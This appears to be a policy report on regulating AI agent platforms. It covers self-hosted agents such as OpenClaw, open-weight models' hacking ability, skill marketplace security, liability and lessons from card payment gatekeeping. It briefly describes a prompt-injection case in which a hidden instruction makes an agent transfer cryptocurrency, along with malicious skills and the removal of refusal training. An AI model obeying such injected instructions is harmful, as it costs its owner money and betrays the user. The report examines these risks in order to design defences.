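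Amazon's shopping agent shows how a platform's interests can conflict with its customers'. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how the agent uses a customer's purchases, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. Customers don't learn how it weighs Amazon's profits or advertising deals against their interests. Disclosing the conflict may not help much, since customers never see the options the agent rejected. Their brief therefore proposes a duty of loyalty, which would require the companies behind an agent to act in the user's best interests within the task.

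Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" that act only for the user, on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud. Such an agent could compare prices across shops or combine several social media feeds without giving any one company control over the result. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support open technical standards, stop platforms from blocking users' agents, and provide computing power and models that the large platforms don't own.

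Kapoor and colleagues take several objections to their proposal seriously. Users may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, as many do with chatbots. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal, and a company that starts out serving users may later change its business. User-controlled agents could also embolden criminals. They reply that their proposal targets harms from platform power and needs separate safety measures.

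Those measures include some gatekeepers. Agents would carry credentials similar to the identifiers and agent cards that Chan and colleagues propose. Independent clearinghouses would check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, and could refuse agents without credentials. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would have one narrow job. That seems optimistic if a single clearinghouse handled most transactions, since agents would then depend on its approval.

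### Certification and the cost of basic duties

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to compare three rules for agents that operate a user's account on an online service. If the service can block any agent, users and agent companies invest too little, because the service could shut them out after they have invested. If users can bring any agent they like, agent companies invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Under the third rule, which the paper offers as a compromise, the service must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest.

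In Zhang and Xu's simulations, the third rule can waste less value than either alternative. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulations show how the argument works but not how large the benefit would be. The result also depends on a certifier that can tell safe agents from dangerous ones at a reasonable price.

Expensive certification would favour large companies. If it cost a hypothetical $20,000 a year, a platform with 10,000 customers would pay $2 per customer, while a newcomer with 50 would pay $400. An established company might therefore welcome an expensive standard. If it helped to write the standard, it could include requirements that its own products already met.

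The best reply is that basic duties needn't be burdensome. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* recommends that marketplaces scan every submission and hold back those with critical warnings until a person has reviewed them. According to the paper, this would stop a very large class of today's malicious skills.

*Context Matters* cites an analysis of 3,984 skills in which 13.4% had a critical flaw. ClawHub grew by about 32,000 listings between March and June 2026. If 13.4% of these new listings needed a review, and each review took half an hour, the work would take roughly 2,100 hours, or four full-time people for three months. The real figure would be higher, because developers also submit updates and some submissions are never listed. A large company could easily afford this, but a volunteer project might need funding or help from other marketplaces.

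The rule has to stay narrow to limit the work it creates. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, so holding back every flawed skill could roughly double the work. The same audit found that skills with executable scripts were 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, so reviewers could reasonably start with those.

Outsiders can also check compliance with some of these duties without trusting the platform. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends tying a user's approval to a fingerprint of the exact version installed, so that a changed skill needs fresh approval. Anyone with the files can recalculate the fingerprint. An auditor could also submit harmless test skills to see whether a marketplace catches them, or compare how quickly it removes its own faulty tools with how quickly it removes its competitors'. Judging whether a platform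 was right to pause a particular agent would be much harder, because the auditor would need to know what the customer wanted.

### Surveillance as a side effect

Duties to monitor agents would also add to the surveillance that worries Chan and colleagues. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several parts of someone's life could infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status, even if the person never disclosed them. Kapoor and colleagues fear that a company could use this knowledge to manipulate people individually, whereas today's advertising relies mostly on statistical patterns.

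Platform companies may have commercial reasons to welcome a duty to keep logs. Stanley notes that a company needs detailed records of what its agents did, and whether it worked, to improve them. Terms of service already allow some reuse. Treude quotes terms that let OpenAI use content to develop its services and let Replit train models on what users publish in public apps. A law that required more logging without restricting reuse would give these companies more material to reuse.

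Governments could also ask for the records. Boulos describes how American law enforcement bought personal flight data from airlines and so avoided needing a warrant. A government could do the same with a log that a platform kept to investigate fraud.

A law could ban companies from using safety logs for advertising, training or product design, and set a date for deleting them. It could also leave the full log with the customer and have the platform keep only a fingerprint of it. If the plumbing firm later reported a theft, an investigator could compare the firm's log with the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. This would work well for an honest victim, but a customer who had used the agent to commit fraud could delete the log.

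## How much would move to self-hosted open-source agents?

Approval prompts, identity checks and permanent logs make a platform less attractive to some customers, who can leave and run agents themselves. Displacement is the movement of an activity from a regulated intermediary to an unregulated one. In the earlier formula, it determines r, the share of stopped activity that resumes elsewhere. Nobody has measured r for AI agents, so any estimate has to start from what customers would lose by leaving and what they could run instead.

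### Degrees of self-hosting

People who host their own agents still depend on other companies. In the mildest form of self-hosting, a user runs the framework on their own computer and pays a company such as Anthropic for the model. The plumbing firm would be doing this if the bookkeeper's nephew installed OpenClaw and connected it to Claude.

A user can go further by choosing an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The largest of these models need powerful machines, which most users would have to rent. The cloud company then knows who the customer is and how much computing they use, but it wouldn't normally read the agent's work. Users who self-host fully run both the framework and the model on their own hardware.

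| Intermediary | Own framework, commercial model | Own framework, open-weight model on rented machines | Everything on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model seller | Receives every request and can suspend the account | None | None |
| Cloud provider | Only if the user rents a machine for the framework | Knows the customer and can cut off the machines | None |
| Code host | Supplies the framework and its updates | Supplies the framework, and often the model | Supplies the framework, and often the model |
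| Registry or marketplace | Involved when the user looks for tools | Involved when the user looks for tools | Involved when the user looks for tools |
| Tool provider | Handles each request to its service | Handles each request to its service | Handles each request to its service |
| Payment service | Handles the model bill and the agent's purchases | Handles the rental bill and the agent's purchases | Handles the agent's purchases |

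Many setups mix these forms. ET Newsroom, a University of Texas site, describes an NVIDIA package called NemoClaw that installs open-weight models locally and includes a "privacy router" for organisations that want to use commercial models such as Claude. ZeroClaw, another agent that runs on the user's own hardware, can connect to more than 70 model providers, according to OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw*. A ZeroClaw user suspended by one provider could probably switch to another within minutes.

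Model sellers have some power over self-hosted agents. *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, an anonymous web page and therefore weak evidence, reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions and made them pay for each use instead. If that is true, a model seller can make a particular self-hosted agent more expensive to run.

### How many people run their own agents

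OpenClaw is by far the best-known self-hosted agent. By 26 August 2026, GitHub users had bookmarked ("starred") its code about 388,000 times and copied ("forked") it to their own accounts about 81,000 times, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Snyk, a software security company, counted about 1.6 million weekly downloads from npm in May, and DepScope's *openclaw* listed almost 3.1 million in June. Among open-source agents for programmers, opencode had 1.5 million weekly downloads and Pi had 1.1 million, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents*.

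None of these figures is a count of people. The Linux Foundation cautions that someone can artificially inflate a project's stars and forks. Repeat downloads inflate the npm figures, as they do the figures for MCP. OpenClaw's developers had released 219 versions by June.

Download counts can also miss users. Claude Code's weekly npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million in spring 2026. Amplifying attributes the fall to Anthropic recommending a different way to install the program, not to people abandoning it.

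A count of running copies is more useful. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a system for classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the public internet in late March. That count excludes copies that owners kept private, as OpenClaw's designers intended, and may include abandoned ones.

One person can also run many agents. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days of its January launch, but a review found only about 17,000 human owners, roughly one for every 88 agents, according to *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* (MacCleery, 2026).

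Some open-source agents run on a hosting company's servers rather than the user's own machine. VentureBeat reports that Kilo sells a hosted version of OpenClaw that customers can start with one click. A platform duty could cover Kilo's customers, though they use the same software as the nephew.

There were probably hundreds of thousands of self-hosted agents by spring 2026, but nobody knows what share of all agents that is, or what share of the harm comes from them. Self-hosters who have never used a platform can't be displaced from one, but they lower s, the share of harmful activity that passes through covered platforms, even if no customer ever leaves.

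### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

People who left a platform and its commercial models could switch to open-weight models that are only months behind, which makes displacement matter more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

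Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Someone who rents machines can therefore use a newer generation of models than someone who runs everything at home.

These figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. It suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag on public tests could be closer to eight months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth.

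The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking, where displacement could do the most damage. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025.

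In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated, using the newer GLM-5.3, that open-weight models were 6–7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but considered it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be true because closed models improved sharply in spring 2026.

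The state-backed group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 relied on Claude, so Anthropic could see its requests and close its accounts. Nine months later, anyone could download a model that performed as well in AISI's simulated attack as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after catching the group. A similar group could now work without a model developer watching. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so its results don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a real company.

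AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests. A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of a model or ban the people who use them, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

The lag hardly matters for everyday work. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices doesn't need the best model, and last year's may do the job just as well.

### Leaving a platform as an economic choice

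A customer chooses a platform because it is worth more to them than the alternative. Let F be the platform's monthly fee, H the monthly cost of running the agent oneself, including labour, and V the monthly value of the services the customer would lose. A new duty also costs the customer B a month, in time, privacy or blocked work. The customer leaves if:

B > H + V − F

The right-hand side is how much better off the customer was on the platform before the duty. Suppose the plumbing firm pays $60 a month. Running the agent itself would take a $20 machine and four hours of someone's time at $40 an hour, so H is $180, and the firm values the platform's extra services at $50. It is $170 a month better off on the platform. If a duty makes the bookkeeper spend half an hour a month approving payments, B is $20, and the firm stays. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out the price of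 the model, which the firm pays either way.)

Suppose a thief with the same fee and costs expects to steal $5,000 a month with an agent that the platform would block. B is $5,000, so the thief leaves. The same duty can therefore cause almost all determined criminals to leave a platform while very few honest customers do.

Labour is a large part of H because self-hosted software needs constant upkeep. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, more than six a day. A platform's engineers deal with such reports for all its customers at once, while someone who runs an agent alone has to notice and install each important update. Many people don't, and more than 15,000 of the exposed instances that *ASTELD* describes had known flaws that let an attacker run code on them directly.

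V includes the platform's ready-made connections to email, storage and accounting services, and a support desk for when one breaks. It also includes security certificates, which a hospital or bank may demand before it gives a supplier access to its data. A small firm that hosted its own agent would have to pay an auditor for its own certificate. Forrester's *Agentic AI Enters Its Enterprise Execution Era* calls OpenClaw "not a turnkey solution" for businesses and warns that agents on users' own machines make it harder to check identities and enforce company rules.

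The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops the software, admits that few organisations run persistent agents and says many IT departments ban them, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise*. The foundation attributes this to the lack of a common standard for security and oversight, though it is also promoting OpenClaw Enterprise, a free control system that adds detailed permissions and audit records to self-hosted agents. OpenAI started that project and handed it to the foundation, which develops it with Red Hat and NVIDIA. The first full version isn't out yet, and the foundation considers the current one suitable for internal trials.

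If OpenClaw Enterprise works well, large companies will lose less by leaving a platform. The simpler setup described in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) may also make it easier for hobbyists and small firms to host their own agents. An estimate of r made today would therefore probably be too low in a few years.

### Which users would leave

Hobbyists are the most willing to host their own agents because many enjoy the work. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac Minis sold out in early 2026 as people bought dedicated machines to run OpenClaw around the clock. But most of these people were probably never customers of an enterprise platform, so a duty on platforms would displace few of them.

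The low prices of open-weight models give firms less reason to leave agent platforms than it might seem. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But a business can save that money without leaving its platform if the platform lets customers choose a cheaper model, as several do. Leaving would then save only the platform's fee, and the business would have to handle the upkeep itself.

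Employees may switch to self-hosted agents even if their employer stays on a commercial platform. VentureBeat describes office workers and programmers who run agents on personal machines to manage their work, much as people once brought their own phones into the office. If the approved platform requires permission too often, a salesperson might quietly move client emails to an agent at home. The company would still be paying for the platform and might not know about the switch.

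Among honest customers, firms with strict privacy needs are the most likely to switch to self-hosting. A law firm could run an open-weight model on its own servers and send nothing to a model developer. AISI lists this privacy among the benefits of such models. If a new duty made platforms store client letters, B would be very high for this firm, and it can afford the technical staff to run its own agents. Its departure might not cause much harm, since it has its own professional duties and reasons to keep records. The firm would also have less reason to leave if platforms kept only a narrow log that omitted the content of letters.

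Criminals would leave if a platform got in their way, and the more capable ones, such as the espionage group, never needed one. Less skilled criminals depend more on ready-made services, so a duty on platforms could still stop some of them, at least until self-hosting becomes as easy as signing up for a website.

For careless business users, r is probably well below the 40% in the earlier invented example, provided the duty costs them little. For determined attackers, the earlier 90% looks reasonable. Both estimates are judgements based on costs and motives, because no study has followed a platform's customers after the platform tightened its rules.

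### What rules on cloud companies would miss

*Beyond Training* examines controls that apply while people use a model, rather than while companies train it. Drawing on earlier research, it concludes that rules relying only on the largest cloud companies would leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned. A model running on a user's own laptop sends nothing to a company that could check who the user is or limit what the agent does.

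The paper rates 20 controls, including customer identification, usage caps and restrictions on tools. Fifteen use technology that large vendors already have in production. It rates 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate and 17 inadequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure.

The ratings for operators between these extremes are more relevant to displacement. All seven controls that directly restrict access or behaviour, such as output filters and off-switches, are rated adequate against an operator with few resources, but none is against one with moderate resources, who can host the model and not use the controls. Cryptographic signatures on tool calls work better against such an operator because they are hard to forge.

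For models on users' own machines, *Beyond Training* falls back on hardware controls, such as tracking where advanced chips are or building off-switches into them. These might work for large data centres. On home computers, they would affect millions of people who buy graphics cards to play games, and they wouldn't cover cards already sold.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 controls and agreed exactly on five. The paper's evidence comes from four commercial vendors, and it doesn't rate the controls separately for home computers. It predicts that open-weight models will account for a growing share of use, but doesn't measure that share. Its conclusion about what cloud rules miss is still sound, because it depends on where the model runs and not on the ratings.

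At least one government scheme seems to have the same gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for hacking risk but apparently doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Duties on code hosts and default marketplaces

People who fully self-host an agent still have to get the software from somewhere, so a law could require code hosts such as GitHub, and the marketplaces that agents use by default, to remove confirmed malware and check popular extensions. Xiong and Zhang found that downloads on ClawHub remained highly concentrated between March and July 2026, so a marketplace could protect many users by checking its most popular skills first.

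Removing the framework would achieve much less. OpenClaw is lawful software with tens of thousands of copies on GitHub alone, and people could host more copies anywhere. Checks on extensions have limits too. Xiong and Zhang tested scanners on a set of skills that reviewers had assessed for risk, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the risky ones. Code hosts can't rely on an author's reputation either. GitHub describes people who copied other contributors' work on OpenClaw to earn badges that made them look trustworthy.

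The case against placing such duties on the software's maintainers is also strong. OpenClaw's maintainers have had to handle thousands of proposed changes and reported problems, and some contributors used automated systems to submit hundreds of changes at once. Snyk's page showed 11,593 open issues. A volunteer who faced fines for missing a dangerous flaw among them might reasonably stop publishing. Users would then have to rely on old code that nobody repairs, or on a copy whose maintainer is anonymous.

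Maintainers also can't satisfy every user with one set of defaults. Users complained when OpenClaw's team restricted which files the agent could reach, and the team risked security incidents when it loosened the restrictions. A legal standard could help the team resist those complaints, but users who disliked the standard could edit the code.

This objection applies less to OpenClaw than to a hobby project. OpenClaw says Red Hat has a dedicated team on the project, including a core maintainer, and Red Hat wants its customers to run such agents on whatever infrastructure they choose. Companies that profit from the software could reasonably pay for security work or take on the duty themselves. OpenClaw has already had help from a GitHub programme, funded by companies and foundations, that trains open-source maintainers in security. More funding of this kind would improve safety more than fining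 unpaid programmers would.

### Conditions set by tool providers

Agents still use tool providers in all three forms of self-hosting, so controls such as a bank's payment limits still work after a user leaves a platform. *Beyond Training* rates usage caps as partly effective even against a state, because anyone using a commercial service at scale still has to go through the provider.

Such limits work much better against fraud, which needs a bank, than against hacking. An agent looking for weaknesses in a company's servers can use open-source tools on its owner's machine, as the espionage group's agents mostly did. The only outside service the agent has to contact is the target's. Strict conditions could also push honest users back to large platforms, as Chan and colleagues fear.

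### Liability for the person who runs the agent

The law could also discourage people from leaving platforms by holding them responsible for agents they run themselves. In the economic example, expected liability would add to H. A firm that moved to OpenClaw to avoid approving payments would know that it might be liable for any payment that went wrong.

It isn't always clear who should pay when an agent causes a loss. In MacCleery's example, an agent transfers $500 in cryptocurrency because a stranger hid an instruction in something it read. The platform, the developer, the marketplace or the owner could each be to blame, but she thinks that under current American law probably nobody is liable. She would require agents to run in isolated environments and keep logs their owners can read, and would hold builders liable for security failures.

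In her example, the owner is also the victim. Making owners pay for such losses would give them a reason to be careful, but few owners can judge whether an agent is secure. Liability is fairer when the owner ignored a clear warning or exposed the agent to the internet, and when someone else suffered the loss. As with fines, the threat of liability would influence a business that wants to stay insured much more than it would influence an anonymous criminal.

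### Voluntary identifiers

Identifiers like those Chan and colleagues propose could also be voluntary and follow an open standard. Tool providers could then offer identified agents higher limits or faster service instead of refusing those without identifiers. Free certification would avoid pricing out hobbyists.

Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index don't tell users or outsiders by default that they are AI. These are prominent commercial products. If few companies have volunteered this information so far, individuals who host their own agents seem unlikely to do so unless they gain something from it.

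Criminals wouldn't join a voluntary identifier scheme, but it could still help a tool provider decide which traffic to examine first. But if most honest agents carried identifiers, providers might start refusing agents without them. Journalists and others with good reasons to stay anonymous would then have to identify themselves or do without an agent.

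## What do payment processors show?

An agent that runs on its owner's computer may still need a bank to move money. Card companies have policed merchants for decades, so their record is evidence of what a gatekeeper can achieve. They helped shut down much of the online trade in counterfeit software. They have also cut off lawful businesses, sometimes after pressure from an official or a campaign group.

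### How card networks control merchants

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) is a study of how sellers of counterfeit drugs and software got paid. It explains that a card payment involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard), the merchant, and the acquiring bank, which provides the merchant's card account. Companies such as Stripe often deal with merchants on the acquiring bank's behalf.

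The network makes rules for its member banks, and each acquiring bank is responsible for its merchants. When a customer disputes a charge and gets the money back (a chargeback), the merchant normally pays, but if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank pays, so processors charge risky merchants more. In 2012, a low-risk shop might pay under 2% of each sale, while an online pharmacy might pay 10% or more and have another 10% of its revenue held back for three to six months.

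Visa also watches how many complaints each bank's merchants generate. For payments where nobody presents a physical card, it calculates:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Visa (2025) classifies a bank's ratio as "above standard" at 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%. If the bank is below 0.5%, Visa looks at individual merchants. In the US, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, a merchant is excessive if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and its ratio reaches 1.5%. This threshold was 2.2% until April 2026.

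Suppose an online shop makes 100,000 sales in a month and gets 1,600 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 1.6%. *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, lists a fine of $8 for each report or dispute, which comes to $12,800. According to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, Visa charges the shop's acquiring bank, which may pass the fine on to the shop. Either way, the bank has a reason to demand better checks from the shop or close its account.

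A merchant that loses its account can't easily open another, because the card networks keep shared lists of merchants that banks have dropped. Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* explains that acquiring banks must check the lists before they accept a merchant, and must add any merchant they drop for fraud, serious rule-breaking or too many chargebacks. Each entry names the owners as well as the business and lasts five years. Most processors automatically reject anyone on the lists.

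Mastercard's *MATCH Pro* describes a warning for banks that have already checked a merchant against Mastercard's list. If one bank finds nothing and another bank later lists that merchant, Mastercard emails the first bank. ClawHub's rules include no comparable warning.

These lists can be harsh on small businesses. In an example from Stripe, a merchant has 125 Mastercard sales in a month and six chargebacks worth $6,250. That exceeds Mastercard's limits of 1% of sales and $5,000, so a bank that closes the account must list the merchant, even if the merchant later wins all six disputes. A bank can remove a Mastercard entry only if it made the entry by mistake or if the merchant has fixed a failure to protect card data. A merchant that has solved its chargeback problem still stays on the list for the full five years.

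American law also requires banks to verify the identity of a business that opens an account and generally to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of it. Banks must also report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the customer. A shared blacklist would be much less useful without identity checks, because a banned merchant could reapply under another name. Some still do so through shell companies. McCoy and colleagues describe criminal middlemen who register these companies in bulk.

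### Tracing spam to a few banks

The best evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from research on email spam. *Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, examined which of the services behind spam would be hardest for spammers to replace. Between August and October 2010, the researchers collected almost a billion web addresses from spam and used automated browsers to visit a sample that covered 98% of them. They focused on sites selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. These sites used 69,002 domain names but belonged to 45 sales programs, which supplied the online shops and paid spammers a commission.

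The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and the card issuer told them which bank had received each payment. Seventy-six purchases were authorised, through just 13 acquiring banks. When the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

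Even when a few providers serve most spammers, they are a chokepoint only if spammers can't easily replace them. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and new web servers were available on demand. A new merchant account took at least five days to arrange, and the provider withheld some of the revenue. The researchers kept buying from the main programs for four months after the study. Many of the programs had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

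Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain online payments to the banks that served spammers. They predicted that investigators could use a few test purchases to update a blacklist of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. Nobody had yet closed accounts on a large enough scale to test this.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

The test came in 2011, when Visa raised its fines and tightened its rules for online pharmacies, and brand owners agreed on a faster complaints process with the card networks. Under that process, a brand owner bought a counterfeit from a website and sent the evidence to the network. The network then identified the website's acquiring bank and asked it to act, threatening fines if it didn't.

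McCoy and colleagues followed 25 drug programs and 15 software programs for more than two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case they could observe, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

After accounts stopped processing orders, the researchers tried to buy from the same programs again to see what the sellers did next. They compared accounts that had received a complaint with accounts that had stopped for other reasons.

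| Result of the next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The last row barely differs between the two groups, though McCoy and colleagues consider the results encouraging. Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. If each account counts equally, about 79% of the stopped activity resumed elsewhere, so r in the earlier formula would be roughly 0.8.

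That figure probably overstates how much business survived. A seller that changed banks lost sales while it looked for a new one, and it often forfeited the money its old bank had held back, which could exceed $1 million. Some sellers also began to demand identity documents from new customers to keep out undercover buyers. One person who advertised for a drug program complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

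After a complaint, 38% of software sellers' accounts led to no further successful purchase, compared with 13% of drug sellers' accounts, though the complaint group included only 16 software accounts. A large software company had pursued every program and every new account the programs opened, so banks came to expect trouble from any software seller. In late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. A Latvian bank that several programs used collapsed at about the same time, but the sellers themselves blamed the closures on the loss of their payment accounts.

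The survivors found ways around the rules:

- Two software programs dropped the products of the company that was complaining. It then had no standing to complain about the rest, and their banks kept them on.
- Drug sellers replaced Viagra and other brands with generic versions, which made trademark complaints harder.
- Nearly 90% of drug sales were correctly labelled as such in 2010. By mid-2012, about 70% carried a false label, such as cosmetics or groceries.
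- One software seller took payments through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.

Some sellers tried Bitcoin, PayPal or Western Union instead, apparently with little success, because ordinary customers wanted to pay by card. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against payments could also limit services that sell attacks on websites.

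In each of these successes, the sellers needed money from large numbers of ordinary consumers, and an investigator could prove a violation with one cheap purchase. Payment firms have a much worse record where the violation is less clear.

### WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

In December 2010, days after WikiLeaks began to publish secret US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it. No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, but Senator Joe Lieberman had publicly urged companies to cut ties with it. PayPal cited a letter in which the State Department called the publication illegal, although the department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks' side, not to PayPal.

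WikiLeaks lost its payment services without a hearing, and it later said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue. The company that collected its donations, DataCell, sued the card networks' Icelandic partner, Valitor, for breach of contract. Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the account in April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began. By then, WikiLeaks had started accepting donations in Bitcoin.

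In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, which put government pressure on banks more systematically. It investigated banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants, and issued more than 50 subpoenas. Four Oaks Bank paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had also published a list of business types that it associated with high risk. The list included payday lending, gun sales and pornography, which can all be lawful, alongside outright scams.

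A bank that read this list could protect itself by dropping every payday lender, honest or not, which is the kind of excessive removal that Hamdani warned about. The lenders had no right to a hearing before their banks dropped them, so in 2014 they sued three federal bank regulators. The FDIC withdrew its list that year, the Department of Justice confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over, and the FDIC settled with the lenders in 2019. Internal investigators at the Department of Justice had found no evidence that its lawyers set out to target lawful lenders, but banks could still have dropped those lenders because doing so was the safest response to an investigation.

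### A sheriff's letter to Visa and Mastercard

Backpage was a classified advertising website with an adult section that carried advertisements for prostitution. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead and told them to "cease and desist" from letting people buy advertisements there. He mentioned the federal money-laundering law. Both companies stopped processing payments for any advertisement on the site, including those for flats and jobs.

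Backpage sued the sheriff, but in August the trial judge, Tharp, refused a preliminary injunction and let a temporary order against Dart expire (*Backpage.com, LLC v. Sheriff Thomas J. Dart*). The Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision five months after the letter, in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015). It held that Dart had violated the First Amendment by threatening the card companies to suppress lawful speech. A memo from his staff had suggested "reminders" of the companies' potential liability. The court also noted that Dart had earlier sued a similar website, Craigslist, and lost. According to EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, the judges treated his campaign as a prior restraint, meaning that the government had suppressed speech before any court found it unlawful.

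The ruling bound the sheriff but did not require Visa or Mastercard to serve Backpage again, and it did not clear the site of wrongdoing. Federal authorities seized Backpage in 2018, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. Dart was right to suspect serious crimes, but the later case went through the courts and targeted the people responsible.

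Some payday lenders saw the Backpage ruling as a good sign for their own lawsuit. Credit Slips' *How Backpage Is Different from Choke Point* (2015) disagreed, arguing that the court had assumed facts that were not in the record and that the two cases were very different. One difference is that bank regulators, unlike a county sheriff, have legal authority to tell banks to manage fraud risk. But in 2024 the US Supreme Court confirmed the broader principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, holding that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf.

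### The removal of games from Steam and itch.io

The First Amendment doesn't stop private groups from asking companies to drop a customer. The Seventh Circuit observed that Dart would have been within his rights as a private citizen. In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. It named Steam, the largest store for computer games, and itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers.

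Within days, Steam's owner, Valve, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed some adult games. Itch.io went further and hid all its adult content from search while reviewing it. It said it had no time to warn developers, and people whose work had nothing to do with the complaint lost sales. Itch.io restored free adult works to search about a week later, but paid ones had to wait while it negotiated with processors.

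It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to the processors and banks, not to Valve, and that processors had then cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. A developer who wanted to appeal could reasonably have been sent from the store to the processor, then to the bank, and then to the card network.

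In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called politicised or unlawful debanking. It told federal regulators to stop discouraging banks from serving lawful customers because of possible damage to the banks' reputations, and to look for past cases of such debanking. In October two bank regulators proposed a rule to make the change on reputation permanent. In December one of them reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including gun sellers and oil companies.

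The order is aimed at banks and their regulators, so it doesn't directly limit card networks' own rules. The proposed Fair Access to Banking Act would cover the networks too. The same problem could arise for agents if a model developer's terms pressured a platform into dropping an extension whose author had no contract with the developer. A law creating platform duties could require whoever made the decision to identify themselves, cite the rule and hear an appeal.

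### How agent platforms compare

| Feature | Card payments | Agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Banks need a licence from the state and membership of a card network | No licence needed |
| Number of firms | Two networks reach most Western consumers, through thousands of banks | No dominant network; possibly hundreds of platforms |
| Whether the activity must pass through them | Almost always, if a seller wants consumers' money | No, because users can host agents themselves |
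| Clarity of the violation | Often clear: a brand owner knows whether it authorised a seller | Often unclear: it depends on what the customer wanted |
| Reversing a transaction | Chargebacks, with money held back to cover them | Possible for some edits and deletions, but not for leaked data |

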